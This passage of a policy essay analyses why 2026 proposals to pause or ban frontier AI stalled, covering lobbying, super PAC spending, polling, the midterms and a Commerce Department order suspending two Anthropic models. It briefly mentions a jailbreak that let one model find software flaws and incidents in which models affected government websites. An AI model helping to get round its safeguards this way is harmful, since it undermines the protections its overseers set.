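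Donald Trump has consistently opposed slowing AI, though his tone has varied. In mid-September, just after Amodei's first essay, he dismissed calls for regulation and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. On 29 September he announced that he and the heads of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it includes internal and external reviews of the technology.

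By early November Trump sounded more flexible, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports in *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026) that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, provided the safeguards did not make the United States fall behind, and that he had repeatedly called talk of AI's dangers a hoax. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. None of these remarks would encourage a Republican committee chair to take up a pause that the president would probably veto.

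Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, suggests an economic motive. He wrote that Trump's team knows AI construction is all that is holding up the economy, and cannot allow a recession. Burry often profits when prices fall, and nobody outside the White House can confirm the motive he describes. But a halt on data centres would have cut investment just before an election.

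### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has made the most detailed case against new rules. In September he said that safety was up to developers and that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Instead of a system of official approvals, he wanted to rely on product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works well for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of a halt fear.

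When Amodei published his proposals for a law at the end of November, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he reasoned that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb and small companies cannot. He also thought the scheme would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

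The concern about costs is reasonable, especially for small companies. If compliance cost $30 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.06% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $60 million would spend half. But a law can exempt smaller companies. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only above $500 million in AI revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's inspection duty applies only above $5 billion. The concern is stronger for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would require a charter for any model trained with 10^25 operations and has no known exemption for small firms.

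The charge of regulatory capture also fits a permanent ban on superintelligence poorly, since a ban would deny the largest companies the product they are racing to build. A temporary pause could help them more, because it would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

### Britain's reasons for not legislating

Narayan, by then in the Cabinet as AI minister, defended not bringing a bill by arguing at Labour's autumn 2026 conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this argument to lawyers. One thought Narayan was "overstating the position", because copyright owners usually enforce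 their rights through civil claims. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit, but can train legally by buying licences.

The point about infrastructure is stronger, but it also supports a ban, because Britain would lose little by prohibiting superintelligence if nobody can build it there.

### Lobbying

Companies had far more access to ministers than campaigners did. lgonza and their co-author used official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The science and technology department alone held 314, roughly five a week, and industry voices outnumbered others there by nearly nine to one.

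The comparison is a little unfair, as the post acknowledges, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies, many of which discuss investment or public contracts. Still, the imbalance matches the result, since ControlAI won over almost half of the previously uncommitted politicians it met, but ministers, whom it hardly met, rejected its bill.

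The AI industry quickly expanded its lobbying in the United States. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported more than $24 million in 2024. Companies do not have to state in these filings whether they supported or opposed a particular bill, so the filings don't show how much of the money was spent opposing a halt.

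### Election money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated AI-related political spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

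Neither network is known to have campaigned for a pause or a ban. Anthropic's chief executive opposes a general pause, so even the pro-regulation money mostly went to much milder measures. A legislator who proposed a halt could expect attacks from one network and could not count on the other for help.

The networks spent most of their money on primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in official election filings that they spent $50.7 million on these races. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Later figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put the spending on Bores higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him.

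Bores lost, although his supporters outspent his attackers by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote for weaker rules. The race may still have frightened other legislators by showing that writing an AI law might bring $8 million of hostile advertising. That effect would appear as bills that members never introduced, so nobody can measure it from election results.

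Election spending by Leading the Future cannot have influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because the group launched in August 2025, almost a year after the veto. Its effect on the RAISE Act is less clear. The bill passed with its prohibition two months before the launch and lost the prohibition some months after it, but Hochul might have demanded the same changes anyway.

### What the polls asked

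Polls have found majorities for every kind of slowdown. The first were about the six-month pause. Roussel and colleagues put support at about 60 per cent, which matches the results for several versions of the question that YouGov asked in April 2023. A poll that month by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with more neutral wording, found only 51 per cent in favour. In 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, and the Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI shortly before it released its superintelligence statement.

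| Pollster and date | US adults polled | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Several samples | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | Pause on AI research, described more neutrally | 51% for, 25% against |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% yes; 9% preferred speed |
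| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe and controllable, or never |

The two polls from April 2023 show how much wording can matter, because support for the same demand differed by seven to ten points, enough to turn a comfortable majority into a bare one. The 64 per cent figure combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI, so it overstates support for a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose. The institute that paid for the poll was also campaigning for a prohibition, although Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll found similar support.

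None of these questions required people to accept a specific drawback, such as a slower economy or a Chinese lead, which made "until proven safe" an easy condition to support. Gallup's question did present a choice, and it drew the largest majority. But it was about safety rules that would slow development as a side effect, and people can want those without wanting a halt.

Support was also shallow. Half of the respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey supported a pause, but only 4 per cent chose AI when asked which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction. A legislator who ignored such voters on AI would probably have lost few of their votes.

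Public opinion has hardened since. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that a September 2026 CNN poll found more than 75 per cent of Americans had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Rouhandeh also reports that seven in ten oppose data centres in their communities. But people can fear AI for many reasons, including lost jobs and higher electricity bills, and a politician can respond to those worries without supporting a ban on superintelligence.

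### The November midterms as a test

Of these worries, it was opposition to data centres that affected votes in the elections of 3 November 2026. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat, although groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican. Democrats took control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

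The ballot measures are the best evidence that public demand can produce a halt when voters decide directly. They are also a biased sample, since campaigners tend to organise such votes where opposition is already strong. The measures concerned particular buildings, and no comparable vote has tested a pause on training. No candidate has clearly won or lost a seat over superintelligence.

AI super PACs had a poor election night, but the results were a weaker test of their influence than they seemed, because the PACs had mostly supported candidates who were going to win anyway. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, most of it before November. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general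 election.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why groups do this. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI networks, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The high overall rate helps convince members of Congress that opposing the industry is dangerous. In an earlier count, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. About two-thirds of that money came from crypto, so the count is weak evidence about AI, but it may still make members less afraid of the next such campaign.

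### Supporters with different first choices

People who want to restrain AI disagree about whether to ask for a ban, a conditional pause, a treaty or only disclosure rules. A legislature can still pass something if enough members will settle for less than their first choice.

Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want some new restriction. Twenty prefer a ban, 25 a conditional pause, and 15 only disclosure. If each will also vote for anything weaker than their first choice, disclosure gets 60 votes, the conditional pause 45 and the ban 20, so only disclosure passes. If the supporters of a ban reject disclosure as cover for the industry, disclosure gets 40 votes and nothing passes.

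California and New York both enacted disclosure laws, which fits this reasoning. But both legislatures had first passed prohibitions on risky releases by large majorities, so division among legislators did not defeat those prohibitions. No one in Congress has voted on a halt, and we can't know how many supporters of one proposal would have accepted another.

Division did weaken the campaign outside the chambers. The Alliance for Secure AI, for instance, would not endorse the superintelligence ban. In October Anthropic published its own bill, which would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed until then. The bill's definition of an AI catastrophe, which required at least 50 deaths, drew a backlash, and a senior policy official then retreated from parts of the bill. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that this added to distrust of the company.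 Officials were already annoyed that Amodei had attended the September gathering with Trump without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites.

Curi found similar irritation with the industry in both parties. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, called it "out of touch with everyday Americans", while Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thought nobody should trust billionaires to keep the public safe. The company leaders asking for limits were therefore poor advocates, because Republicans could suspect them of seeking an advantage over start-ups and Democrats could doubt their sincerity.

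Breese describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms, such as damage to mental health. Superintelligence is hard to define, which gives undecided legislators another reason to start with present harms. A coalition can include both concerns, but parliamentary time is short, and a bill on one may leave no time for the other.

### A halt that needed no new law

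In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without asking Congress. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not identify its users' nationalities at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

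In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government issued the directive because officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that let Fable find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier models.

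On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June he ended all the controls, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The legal basis was export-control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), considers this use novel because the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item and had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A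 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended before the end of the month.

The order had almost none of the protections in the FRONTIER Act. The government did not publish it, and the letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government had enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it.

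Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. The administration thus rejected general rules but was willing to stop a particular company. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that after such an episode the government's voluntary arrangements for reviewing new models are voluntary in name only. In late June, another developer limited a launch to a small group of partners at officials' request.

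Safety may not have been the only motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and noted that the government already had a difficult relationship with Anthropic. If hostility to Anthropic was the real reason, the order is poor evidence that officials would stop a developer they favoured more for the same fault.

The order also did much less than a pause on development would. It cut off access to two finished models but left Anthropic's American staff free to train others. Export law gives officials no obvious way to stop a company from training a model in the United States with American employees. A halt on training that lasted for years would almost certainly need a new statute, because courts could strike down an order based on a strained reading of an old one, and the next Secretary could withdraw the order with another letter.

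### Which explanations can be separated

The June order shows that a willing executive could halt releases quickly without Congress, so Congress's inaction was not the only obstacle. The state vetoes show that legislative majorities were not enough without the governor's support. Together, the order and the vetoes make executive opposition the best-supported explanation for why release bans and Maine's data centre halt stalled. It is a less complete explanation for the superintelligence bans, which had not demonstrated majority support in any chamber.

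In Congress, the Trump administration's opposition and control of the agenda have effects that are impossible to separate for now, because the committee chairs are also Republicans. Some of them might have blocked the bills even if Trump had been neutral. Donors' influence is equally hard to distinguish from sincere belief, since a Republican who thinks regulation will help China would vote the same way with or without a contribution.

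The new Congress will make it easier to tell why the bills stalled. Democrats will chair the committees from January. Rouhandeh reports that on Newsweek's scale from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), congressional Democrats average 1.97 on data centres and Republicans 3.64. If Democrats hold markups and Trump vetoes what passes, the president was the main obstacle. If the bills still get no markup, Republican control of the agenda was not the only reason they stalled, and supporters will have to consider how few of their colleagues want a halt.
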